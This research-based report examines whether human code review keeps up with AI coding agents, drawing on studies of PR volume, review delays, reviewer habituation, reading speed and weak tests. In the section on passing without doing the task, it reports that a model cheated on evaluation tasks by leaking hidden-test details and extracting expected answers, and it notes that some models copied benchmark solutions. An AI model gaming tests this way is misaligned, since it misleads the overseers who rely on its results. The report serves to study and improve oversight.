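A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it. If a developer repairs the fault with a new PR instead, the revert count stays the same. Agents make repairs easier, so teams may now revert less often for the same number of faults. He and colleagues estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer produced 2.6 times as many bug-fix PRs as they otherwise would have, compared with 1.8 times for all PRs. They could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

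Even with a flat revert rate, total reverts rise as the number of PRs grows. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times what they would have been without AI.

In their results, AI-authored PRs were about 7 percentage points less likely to be reverts. This is easy to misread because it measures who opened the PR that undid a change, not whether the undone work came from an agent or a person. It may mean only that people still do most reverting by hand.

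In research code, the most damaging errors often cause no visible failure. If an agent lets test examples leak into the training data, the script runs, the tests pass and the accuracy looks better than it should. Researchers have no reason to revert a change that seems to have worked, so a flat revert rate is much weaker evidence that review is keeping up for experiments than for a product that customers use daily.

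### Whether the extra code becomes finished software

If review holds work back, output should rise much more at the writing stage than at the end of the process. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University looked for this pattern in Jellyfish data on more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* describes how they identified when each company began using coding agents, then used a difference-in-differences method to compare companies that started at different times.

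After agents arrived, companies produced 30% more lines of code, 20% more commits (the saved sets of changes that make up a PR) and 23% more PRs. The rate at which they completed the tasks and features in their planning software did not change significantly, and neither did the size or complexity of those tasks. The average time from submitting a PR to merging it rose by 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*.

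Those days include the time each PR sat waiting, although they are often called review time. They can be used to estimate the backlog, because the average number of items in a steady queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one stays. A company that received 10 PRs a day, each open for about 7 days, would have had about 70 open at any time. With 23% more arrivals, each open for 10.48 days, it would have about 129. The backlog is 83% larger, although the company may still be merging PRs as fast as they arrive.

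Reviewers at these companies do not seem to have relaxed their standards. The share of PRs on which they requested changes nearly doubled, and comments per PR rose by 35%. The share of employees who reviewed code rose by 14%. By March 2026, 80% of the companies used some form of AI review, but AI wrote only 23.3% of the review comments. The company studied by He and colleagues moved much of its review to AI and reduced its overall delay, while delays grew at the companies in the Harvard study, which relied more on people.

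Press accounts of the paper disagree on some figures. TechRadar's opening summary applies the 49% rise to comments, while the body of the article and the other accounts give 35% for comments. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* reports that AI carried out 10.8% of reviews, whereas UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* gives 10.8% as AI's share of merge requests, another name for PRs.

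Jellyfish has published results that seem to conflict with the longer delays. Its post on a preliminary version of the Harvard paper, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, also reported no significant increase in features shipped, but added that PRs were moving through the process faster. Jellyfish's *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?*, an analysis of 13 weeks to January 2026, likewise reported more PRs and falling cycle times. The longer delays and the shorter cycles could both be right if cycle time includes writing the code. If writing takes three days less and merging takes two days more, the whole cycle is a day shorter even though review is slower.

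A study that finds no significant change may also have missed a gain that was too small or too recent to detect. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, did find a gain, using records of more than 100,000 GitHub developers and their use of AI. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised commits by 40%. The cumulative gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work alone. The number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

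The paper attributes this narrowing to human bottlenecks at the later stages. IT Brew reports that, with agents that write code alongside the developer, lines of code rose by 741%, PRs by 65% and releases by 20%. That is 8.4 times as many lines but only 1.65 times as many PRs, so most of the narrowing happened before anyone submitted a PR. Some of it may come from developers checking their own code, and some from longer code for the same job. Formal review can account only for part of the smaller drop between PRs and releases, which also depends on whether anyone wants another release.

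Companies that sell tools to software teams have published larger numbers, which are best treated as leads to follow up. Two sets come from Faros AI, and secondary posts sometimes mix up their results. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that in Faros's 2025 study of more than 10,000 developers, teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more PRs and had 91% longer review times. A later Faros study of 22,000 developers, cited in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*, compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI adoption. It found a 441.5% rise in median time in review and a 31.3% rise in PRs merged without review. Other changes between those periods could have contributed, and if the 31.3% is a rise in the number of unreviewed PRs rather than their share, it may partly reflect growth in PRs overall. The Finnish outlet ETN, in *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin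 kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, reports LinearB's analysis of 2.7 million PRs, in which agents' PRs waited more than five times as long for review as other PRs. One explanation it offers is that nobody clearly owned them. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites data from CircleCI, which sells automatic testing. CircleCI's customers ran 59% more automatic build and test jobs, but the median team completed 7% fewer on its main branch, the shared version of its code. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, so failing tests may have delayed the work before it reached a reviewer.

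### Who reviews agents' PRs in open projects

Much of the evidence above concerns teams, in which one person's agents add to another person's queue. Raida and Hou's *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) examines who handles agents' PRs. It covers 25,264 PRs that agents opened between May and July 2025 in projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, and identifies everyone who reviewed, commented on, changed or closed each one. According to Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, a single developer both reviewed and changed the code in 78.9% of cases. The share rises to nearly nine in ten when PRs that one person reviewed but left unchanged are included.

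The fan-out formula describes this arrangement, which persisted even in small teams with more than 30 agent PRs over the three months. Few projects were near a limit, though. The median project had one or two agent PRs in that period, and only 25 projects produced them at the rate of a professional developer.

Pull requests that one person handled merged 81.2% of the time, compared with 80.3% for those that several people handled. This does not establish that one reviewer is as good as several, because single reviewers mostly handled new features while groups mostly handled repairs, and the data do not include later reverts or bug fixes.

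The share of agents' PRs that count as reviewed depends heavily on whether AI reviews are included. In the projects that Duma and colleagues studied, about 71% of agents' PRs had some recorded review, slightly more than people's PRs. But AI alone carried out 58% of the reviews of agents' PRs, so a person took part in reviewing only about 30% of all agents' PRs.

Review of agents' work is not declining everywhere. Agarwal and colleagues studied practitioners' opinions, along with GitHub data on projects that received PRs from agents. The share of these projects that merged all agent PRs without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Projects may have learned from early mistakes, or introduced rules as agents became common. The data measure whether a review took place, but not how thorough it was.

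### Review in open-source AI research

The closest evidence we have on a researcher directing agents comes from Bodkin and colleagues, who proposed testing whether AI researchers understand the work they approve. They analysed 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. They counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks, and they detected AI use from traces such as a coding tool's signature in a commit. By the end of the study period, these traces appeared in about 17% of pull requests, which is a minimum because many tools leave no trace.

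The study put 42 accounts in a separate group called fleet operators, each of which had merged at least 300 PRs in at least one quarter of the study period. The table gives the share of merged PRs with a human review in June 2026, calculated in three ways.

| Group | Every PR counts equally | Repositories weighted by contributors | Every PR counts equally, 332 steadily active repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
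| No AI use detected | 78.8% | 78.2% | 82.4% |
| AI use detected | 71.2% | 78.1% | 75.2% |
| Fleet operators | 19.8% | 43.9% | 43.6% |

When every PR counts equally, PRs with detected AI use are less likely to have a human review. The median gap over the nine months was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the comparison uses each repository's review rate and gives more weight to repositories with more regular contributors.

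Suppose one project has ten contributors and reviews 80 of its 100 AI-written PRs, while another has two contributors and reviews 180 of 300. Counting every PR equally gives a review rate of 260 out of 400, or 65%. Weighting each project's rate by its number of contributors gives (10 × 80% + 2 × 60%)/12, or about 77%. The weighted rate is higher because the smaller project, which reviews a lower share of its PRs, produces most of the PRs but has few of the contributors.

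The 71% figure is useful to someone who relies on AI-written code and wants to know how likely it is that a person other than the PR's author reviewed it. The weighted figures are better for judging whether the typical contributor works on a project that treats AI-written PRs differently, and they suggest that the typical contributor does not. The gap comes from repositories with many AI-written PRs for each contributor. Overload would appear in those repositories, but they may also contain more experimental code that nobody thought worth reviewing.

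The fleet operators matter more to the overall trend. People reviewed about 77% of all merged PRs in the sample in March 2024 and about 68% in June 2026. Without the fleet operators, the figures are 78% and 77%. Almost all of the decline therefore comes from a few dozen accounts, whose share of merged PRs rose from 4% to 15%. In the second quarter of 2026, they averaged about 550 merged PRs each, which is eight or nine per working day.

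These accounts resemble people who run many agents at once, but Bodkin and colleagues defined them only by volume and did not check whether AI had written their PRs. Some may be using scripts to release routine updates. New repositories also explain much of the fall in human review. People reviewed about half of the fleet operators' PRs in early 2024, and in the repositories that were active throughout, that share fell only to a median of about 40%.

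Bodkin and colleagues also counted the comments human reviewers left on specific lines of code. In March 2024, PRs with no detected AI use received 3.9 comments of this kind per 1,000 changed lines. By June 2026, that rate had fallen to 1.82, and PRs with detected AI use received 1.44. Bodkin and colleagues see the decline as a sign that reviewers may be paying less attention.

In the same data, the decline is smaller when measured per PR. Reviewed PRs with no detected AI use went from about 1.4 comments each to 1.1, and those with detected AI use also received 1.1. Over the same period, the average reviewed PR with no detected AI use grew from about 370 changed lines to 600, and the average with detected AI use was about 770. Reviewers therefore commented slightly less on each PR even though each contained far more code. Some of that code needs little attention, because the line counts include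 generated files and files copied from other projects. Measuring how much attention the rest lost would require excluding those files and recording how long reviewers spent reading the remaining code.

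## Reading agents' code, and what skimming misses

How many errors a reviewer catches depends on what she looks for and how fast she reads.

### What a careful reader does

A careful reader first works out what the change is for. The guide *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them*, from GitHub, which also sells an AI reviewer, advises asking for a smaller pull request if the reader can't describe its purpose in one sentence. The reader then considers the approach, including whether the project already has code that does the same job. Agents often write a new function without checking for an existing one, so the guide recommends a quick search for existing equivalents of each new function.

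Next she picks the parts where a mistake would do the most harm and follows the data through them from input to result. She considers what would happen with unusual values, such as zero or an empty file. Finally, she looks for missing code, such as a permission check the agent didn't write, because the screen highlights only the lines the agent changed. A checklist can help, though *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a research survey, reports that checklists benefit complex reviews but may make simple ones worse.

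GitHub's ten-minute schedule for a review allots three minutes to tracing the most important path through the code. Ten minutes is too short to read a large change in full, so the reviewer chooses what to read closely.

The training experiment described earlier shows how these steps can catch an error that a skim would miss. The researcher asked an agent to compare the old start to training with a gentle one, in which the model makes smaller adjustments at first. Suppose that the main function, after the agent's edits, looks like this:

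```python
def run_job(gentle):
    warmup = 300 if gentle else 1
    check_every = 100 if gentle else 500  # watch the gentle start closely
    errors = []
    for step in range(1, 3001):
        train_step(rate=FULL_RATE * min(1, step / warmup))
        if step % check_every == 0:
            errors.append(measure_error())
    return min(errors)
```

The function trains a model for 3,000 steps. The adjustments grow to full size over the first 300 steps with the gentle start. The function measures the model's error on a random sample of text at regular intervals, and at the end it returns the lowest error it measured.

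A reader who skims the code finds nothing wrong. The names are clear, the formula for the gentle start is right, and the reason in the comment for measuring more often is sensible. The script runs and its tests pass. All the jobs use the same data and the same number of steps.

But the two kinds of job get different numbers of measurements, and the function keeps only the best one from each job. Each measurement is slightly off because it uses a random sample. Suppose the error has levelled off by step 2,000 and the measurements scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1% of that value. In the last 1,000 steps, a gentle job gets ten measurements and an old-style job gets two. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, the lowest of ten averages about 1.5% below the true value, and the lowest of two about 0.6% below. Even if the gentle start makes no difference, it therefore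 looks about 1% better, which is the improvement the agent reported.

Rerunning a job wouldn't reveal the problem, because every repeat has the same bias. The last line predates the agent's edits, so a reviewer who reads only the highlighted changes may miss it. A careful reader traces the reported number back from that line and asks how the list of errors filled up. She can also catch the mistake by noticing that nothing in the function gives both kinds of job the same number of measurements.

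### How fast people can read and still find errors

Many of the figures on reading speed come from formal inspections, in which team members prepared separately and then went through the code together. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) summarises several of these studies. The table uses the paper's figures from Russell's 1991 study, and the last column is the product of the first two.

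| Lines read per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

People who read five times as fast found about as many errors per hour, so skimming can feel productive. But they missed far more errors. At these rates, a slow reader would spend five hours on 750 lines and find about 28 errors, while a fast reader would spend one hour on them and find six.

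Speed may not explain all of the difference. Errors take time to discuss and record, so code with many errors slows its readers down. But other studies also link faster reading to finding fewer errors. In figures from Basili and Perricone, the errors found per 100 lines fell from 1.6 at 50 lines an hour to 0.6 at 200. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports on five aviation software projects in which developers reviewed their own code at over 700 lines an hour and caught 14% of the defects. Their colleagues then inspected it at just over 200 lines an hour and caught 68%. The colleagues were also seeing the code afresh, which probably helped.

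The most familiar limits on review size and speed come from a 2006 study at Cisco, where fifty developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product over ten months, for a total of 2,500 reviews. Smart Bear, which sold the review software they used, analysed the results. *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, its article for AgileConnection, reports that reviewers found far fewer defects per line once a change exceeded 200 lines. It recommends reviewing at most 400 lines at a time, and no more than 400 to 500 lines an hour. It concludes that a reviewer who goes faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

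The article also recommends stopping after an hour, a limit it gets by dividing 400 lines by 400 lines an hour. It adds that concentration generally drops after 60 to 90 minutes, but presents no data on session length. The defect counts have problems too. According to the blogger Conley, who read the full study, the analysts did not fully trust the defect records in the software and instead counted defects in the discussions of 300 randomly chosen reviews. They treated any change that would not have happened without the review as a defect, so the count includes more than bugs.

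Later research supports the limit on size better than the exact speeds. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites a 2017 study in which larger changes did worse on every measure of review effectiveness, and a 2019 study that found reviews of smaller changes more effective. It also quotes Google's guidance that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size for a change and 1,000 lines is usually too large.

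These speeds are much lower than the 20 to 40 lines a minute mentioned earlier for careful readers, which is 1,200 to 2,400 lines an hour. Smart Bear would barely consider that reading. At 400 lines an hour, or about 6.7 a minute, a person could keep up with only two-thirds of the output of one agent writing 10 lines a minute, instead of the four agents in the earlier example.

How much of a working day review takes depends on the size of the PRs. The median PR at the company that He and colleagues studied had 61 changed lines, which take about nine minutes to read at 400 lines an hour. The average reviewed PR with detected AI use in Bodkin and colleagues' sample had about 770 lines, which would take nearly two hours at that speed if all of them needed reading. All these speeds come from code that people wrote, and the right speed for agents' code may differ.

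### What reviewers at one company report

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers at one large multinational software company how agents had changed their work. Developers there have wide access to AI tools. The researchers interviewed 24 developers, most of them chosen because they had reviewed the most PRs. Then, in July and August 2026, they emailed a survey to 28,130 randomly chosen people who had recently commented on PRs, and 2,590 gave usable answers.

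The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review, or 15 to 25% of a 40-hour week. That is more than the 10 to 15% that Monperrus reports for large organisations before agents, but it still counts against the claim that review takes most of a developer's time, at least for a typical developer at this company.

Only some respondents were asked about difficulties. The first column of figures in the table shows the share who met each problem in at least half of their reviews or at least half the time. The other two columns compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding, and each comparison is based on about 240 to 320 people.

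| Problem | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

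Reviewers are therefore seeing more large changes, and the older studies found that they catch fewer defects per line in those. They also feel more pressure to read quickly. One interviewee told Newman and colleagues that people "want an approval, they don't want a review". Of the respondents, 56% said review had become more mentally draining, while 24% disagreed. In addition, 53% said they had less patience and focus for it.

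One interviewee described a subtly incorrect code change by an AI system. It fixed the assigned problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone viewed their mail, and the team realised this only after merging it into the shared code. To catch such an error, a reviewer has to know what else depends on the changed lines.

Reviewers find it harder to work out what a change is for when its author can't explain it. They used to be able to ask why the author chose one method over another, but some interviewees now hear that the AI did it that way and the author left it. These interviewees also find it harder to decide how closely to read, because a colleague's good record no longer helps if nobody knows how much of the code that colleague wrote or checked.

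Some of the feared problems did not increase. Missing evidence of testing had become less common for 34% of respondents and more common for another 34%. PR descriptions without enough context had become less common, with 47% seeing fewer and 20% seeing more. Authors were also less likely to ignore reviewers' comments. Respondents reported no significant change in how often PRs merged without a review they had wanted to give.

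The interviewees complained more than the survey respondents about repeated mistakes and authors who mishandled comments. Newman and colleagues suggest this may be because the interviewees had heavier review loads and some worked on older code that AI handles badly. If so, the survey average may understate these problems for someone who directs or reviews many agents.

All these results are self-reported. Respondents had to remember what review was like before AI, and people who were struggling may have been more likely to answer. Reviewers who feel less thorough may still catch the important errors. But they can't report subtle errors they never noticed, so the 27% could be too low.

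### How reading turns into approval by habit

The rise in silent approvals at the company that He and colleagues studied suggests that reviewers often start skimming because they have too much work. They are also more likely to skim a PR if its code looks as if it needs no attention.

Agents' code often looks neat. Untidy code can warn a reviewer that its author was careless or confused, but an agent can write a wrong function as neatly as a correct one. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for duplication of existing code, a fault that neat code can hide. For each PR, they compared every new function with every function already in the project and recorded the closest match in meaning, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Agents' PRs averaged 0.29 and people's averaged 0.15. This part of the study covered only one project, with 617 PRs.

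Huang and colleagues then used a language model to classify the emotions in review comments on 3,858 PRs. Comments on agents' PRs were more often neutral or joyful and less often angry or disgusted. They suggest that reviewers may lower their guard because the code looks plausible. They infer this from tone, which is a weak measure of attention, and reviewers may see little point in getting angry with a machine. GitHub's guide goes further and says reviewers feel better about approving agents' code, but the study did not measure that.

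Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, either by accepting its wrong answers or by missing problems it doesn't point out. Reviewers of agents' PRs have many chances to do both. In the data from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, only 8% of agents' reviewed PRs had no AI reviewer, compared with 25% of people's. A person who sees passing tests and an AI reviewer's comments may assume that the detailed checking is done. The data don't show how often this happens.

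Reviewers find it harder to keep looking for errors when errors are rare. People miss a larger share of the things they search for, such as weapons in luggage scans, when those things are rare. If one in 20 of an agent's PRs contains a serious error, a reviewer who approves all of them unread will be right 95% of the time, and if the errors are subtle, she may not hear about the other 5% for months. She learns from experience that close reading rarely finds anything. Luggage scans differ from code in many ways, so this makes it plausible that reviewers approve PRs out of habit but doesn't establish that they do.

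Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined the records of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent PRs in open-source projects. They divided each person's reviews, in chronological order, into ten groups. From the first group to the last, the share of reviews that approved the PR rose from 28% to 42%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The approval rate for PRs written by people in the same projects fell during the first half of 2025, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything.

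The median time from when a PR was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues think the PRs spent longer in the queue while reviewers spent less time reading them. They conclude that the explanation that best fits the results is that reviewers approved PRs out of habit as their workload grew.

Another possible explanation is that the agents improved. Better code deserves more approvals and needs fewer comments, so the fall in comments fits both explanations. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, but they found that approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which counts against a general improvement in the agents. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up using the same dataset, found that PR size did not explain the effect. But reviewers who also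 direct the agents may have learned to give them better instructions, and that would make approvals rise with experience too.

Other evidence suggests that reviewers are cautious about agents' code. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trust agents' PRs less than people's. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code. Agarwal and colleagues contrast the trend that Yu and colleagues found with their own finding that human review of agents' PRs has become more common. Both could be true, since more PRs may now have a human reviewer while each experienced reviewer reads less closely.

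### Missing an error and losing understanding

A reviewer who skims can miss an error in the change she is reviewing. She can also lose track of how the code works, even if every change she approves is correct. We could measure missed errors by planting some and counting how many she finds. To measure her understanding, we would have to ask her to explain the code or predict what it will do.

A researcher who loses her understanding of the code will find later changes harder to review. In the training example, a researcher who knew that the script keeps the lowest error would have had good reason to worry about a change in how often it measures the error. After months of approving edits she barely read, she might no longer know this. She would then need longer to review each change properly, or she would miss more problems.

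*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) provides the best evidence that using AI can reduce understanding. In its randomised experiments, developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. According to Anthropic's account of the research, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers who had used Python at least weekly for over a year. They had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

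The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, a statistically significant difference. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, which is much of what a reviewer does. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be chance. Participants without AI made more mistakes, and Anthropic suggests that they learned to debug by fixing them.

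Scores within the AI group varied widely with how people used the assistant. The four who handed over all the coding finished fastest and averaged 39%. Another four, who kept asking the assistant to find and fix their errors, were slow and averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%. Two who let the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable participants may have chosen the approaches that scored higher. Still, the scores of the last pair suggest that someone can let AI write the code and understand it afterwards, if they take the time to ask about it.

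The participants in the experiment were learning something new with a chat assistant, and they were tested immediately afterward. An experienced researcher who directs agents in a field she knows well may lose less, or lose it more slowly. But she may take even less part in writing the code than the participants who handed everything to the assistant.

Newman and colleagues asked respondents whether review had become less useful for keeping up their understanding of the shared code; 43% agreed and 38% disagreed. Some interviewees didn't want to fully automate review because they would lose this benefit, and one called review his main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

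## Testing and merging agents' work

A reviewer who can't read every line has to rely on tests for the rest. A test suite can run hundreds of checks while she does something else, but how much reading it can replace depends on what the tests check and who wrote them.

### What a pass establishes

A passing test shows that the code gave the expected result on the inputs someone chose. It provides no evidence about other inputs, and the expected result may itself be wrong.

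A passing test run can mislead a reviewer in four ways. The tests may not cover the faulty behaviour. The agent may have written both the tests and the code from the same misunderstanding. It may have found a way to pass the tests without doing the task. Or the tests may check for the wrong behaviour.

Even tests that people chose for scoring agents have gaps. SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of coding tasks from the history of real software projects, scores an agent's code by running tests on it. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic screening flagged some of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, and experienced engineers examined those. In 9.4% of the 731, the flaw the engineers reported most often was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found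 this flaw in 4.1%.

Many teams track line coverage, the share of the code's lines that run during the tests. Code with high coverage can still be poorly tested, because a line can run without any test checking what it did. According to *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026), AI-written tests may pass while leaving out meaningful checks or asserting something that is true by definition.

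### When the agent tests its own misunderstanding

In the training script described earlier, the agent measured the model's error every 100 steps with the gentle start but only every 500 steps with the old one. Suppose a helper function counts the measurements in each kind of job. An agent testing its own code might write the first test below, while a person who remembered that the jobs should differ only in how they start would write the second.

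```python
def test_written_from_the_code():
    assert count_measurements(gentle=True) == 30
    assert count_measurements(gentle=False) == 6

def test_written_from_the_instruction():
    assert (count_measurements(gentle=True)
            == count_measurements(gentle=False))
```

A test fails if the statement after `assert` is false. The first test passes, but it will fail if someone later corrects the script. The second test fails immediately, which exposes the mistake in the script.

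*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how well language models' tests catch faults in their own code. Five models solved short programming problems, and the study kept only wrong solutions that failed no more than half of a problem's reference tests. Each model then wrote tests. Tests written in the same conversation, after the faulty code, caught about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when the model started a fresh conversation and saw only the task description. Average line coverage was above 95% in both cases, so it did not reveal the difference. Asking the models to reason step by step about the code before writing tests did not help.

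Most of these models were small and the tasks were exercises, but *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) found the same effect with larger models and real bugs. The study used 318 methods (small units of code) from open-source Java projects, each in a buggy and a repaired version. When models were given the buggy version, 3.84% of the tests they wrote expected the buggy behavior and 2.98% caught the bug, compared with 0.46% and 8.51% when they were given the repaired version. The models that wrote the most bug-catching tests from repaired code also tended to write the most tests that expected the buggy behavior when given buggy code, so a more capable model may not solve the problem.

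Zhao and colleagues also tried hiding the code from the model. The model first described what each method was meant to do, then wrote tests from that description alone. On average, its tests caught the bug in 73 of the 318 methods, up from 45.

### When the agent passes without doing the task

METR (2026) encountered a different problem in June, when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, which METR defined as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task did not allow. In one task, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

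| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first and last estimates use the same attempts, yet one is more than twenty times the other. METR does not consider any of the three robust. It detected cheating in every attempt at several long tasks, so excluding the cheating attempts left no data on those tasks.

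These results give anyone who leaves agents alone for hours a reason to check how the agents got the tests to pass, though they don't measure how often agents cheat in everyday work. METR believes the prompt and the exact wording of a task also affect the rate, and this model had the highest detected rate of any public model METR had tested with the same software. A reviewer can start by checking whether the agent edited or skipped any tests and whether it had access to the expected answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

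### When the test is wrong

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of an older benchmark of 500 tasks. Three engineers had already screened each task for such flaws. For the audit, at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts.

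They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description did not mention. One task was to make a program take account of type hints, notes in code about what kind of data to expect. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution without a function of that name failed.

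OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for models, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the 500. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, including those with tests that check too little.

In an ordinary project, a wrong test takes up human time because someone has to work out whether the test or the code is at fault. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) notes that wrong expectations in tests an agent has written can also misdirect the agent's repairs. The agent may change correct code until it passes a wrong test, and the reviewer then sees only that the test passed.

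### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

METR (2026) compared test results with the judgment of people who decide what to merge. In the study, published in March, four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 agent-written PRs, most of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The PRs came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the maintainers did not know which ones agents had written.

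The maintainers also reviewed 47 human PRs that the projects had merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore expressed the agents' results as a share of that rate. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the agent PRs that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower in maintainer review than on the tests.

Maintainers rejected half of the PRs. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the intended problem, and the tests had missed these errors.

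The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer could usually revise a PR after review. The maintainers also reviewed without their usual automatic checks. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the problems, and newer models may do better. The study is good evidence that passing these tests did not mean a PR was ready to merge, but it does not show how current agents compare with people.

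METR found little sign of the overly strict tests that OpenAI reported. It had maintainers check some PRs that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and they accepted one of these PRs for only one task. METR's sample was small and not random, while OpenAI looked specifically at tasks on which models kept failing.

### How much confidence a pass adds

Suppose that 70% of an agent's changes are correct. Correct changes pass the tests 95% of the time and wrong ones pass 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 changes, the results would be:

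| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 665 | 90 | 755 |
| Fail | 35 | 210 | 245 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Of the 755 changes that pass, 665 are correct, so a pass raises the reviewer's confidence from 70% to 88%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(correct | pass) = (0.7 × 0.95)/(0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.88

The tests have caught 210 of the 300 wrong changes without taking any of her time. But if she merges 20 passing changes unread, about 2.4 of them will be wrong.

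The result depends heavily on how often wrong changes pass. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, tests written after the faulty code caught only 14% of faults. If wrong changes pass 86% of the time, a pass would raise confidence that a change is correct only from 70% to 72%, and an average of 5.6 in every 20 passing changes would be wrong. This is a pessimistic case, because the experiment left out the faults that were easiest to detect.

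The reviewer could add a second test, written from the instruction by someone who hasn't seen the code. If this test has the original pass rates of 95% for correct changes and 30% for wrong ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first test, then 632 of the 665 remaining correct changes and 27 of the 90 wrong ones pass. Confidence that a passing change is correct rises to 96%, and on average only 0.8 of every 20 changes that pass both tests are wrong.

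A second test adds much less if it is based on the same misunderstanding as the first, so whether tests would fail on different mistakes matters more than how many there are. If 90% of the wrong changes that passed the first test also pass the second, 81 wrong changes get through and confidence stays at about 89%.

An AI system can write the second test in a fresh conversation, but it may misread an ambiguous instruction the same way twice. A person can help most by writing down the expected results for a few cases before the run begins. In the training example, she would need only one sentence saying that both kinds of job must measure the error equally often.

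An agent that can see the tests often keeps editing until they pass, which makes a pass weaker evidence that the code is correct. Suppose it reworks all 245 failing changes. The 35 correct ones stay correct, half of the 210 wrong ones become correct, and the other half pass but are still wrong. All 1,000 changes now pass and 805 are correct, more than before. But the share of passing changes that are correct falls from 88% to 80.5%, so an average of 3.9 in every 20 are wrong. Tests that the agent has never seen avoid this problem because it can't adjust its code to fit them.

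### The human time that merging takes

After a reviewer approves a change, someone still has to merge it. The agent started from a copy of the shared code, and other people and agents have often changed the shared code since. The change has to be combined with the current version, which may require a person to resolve conflicts, and the checks have to run again on the result.

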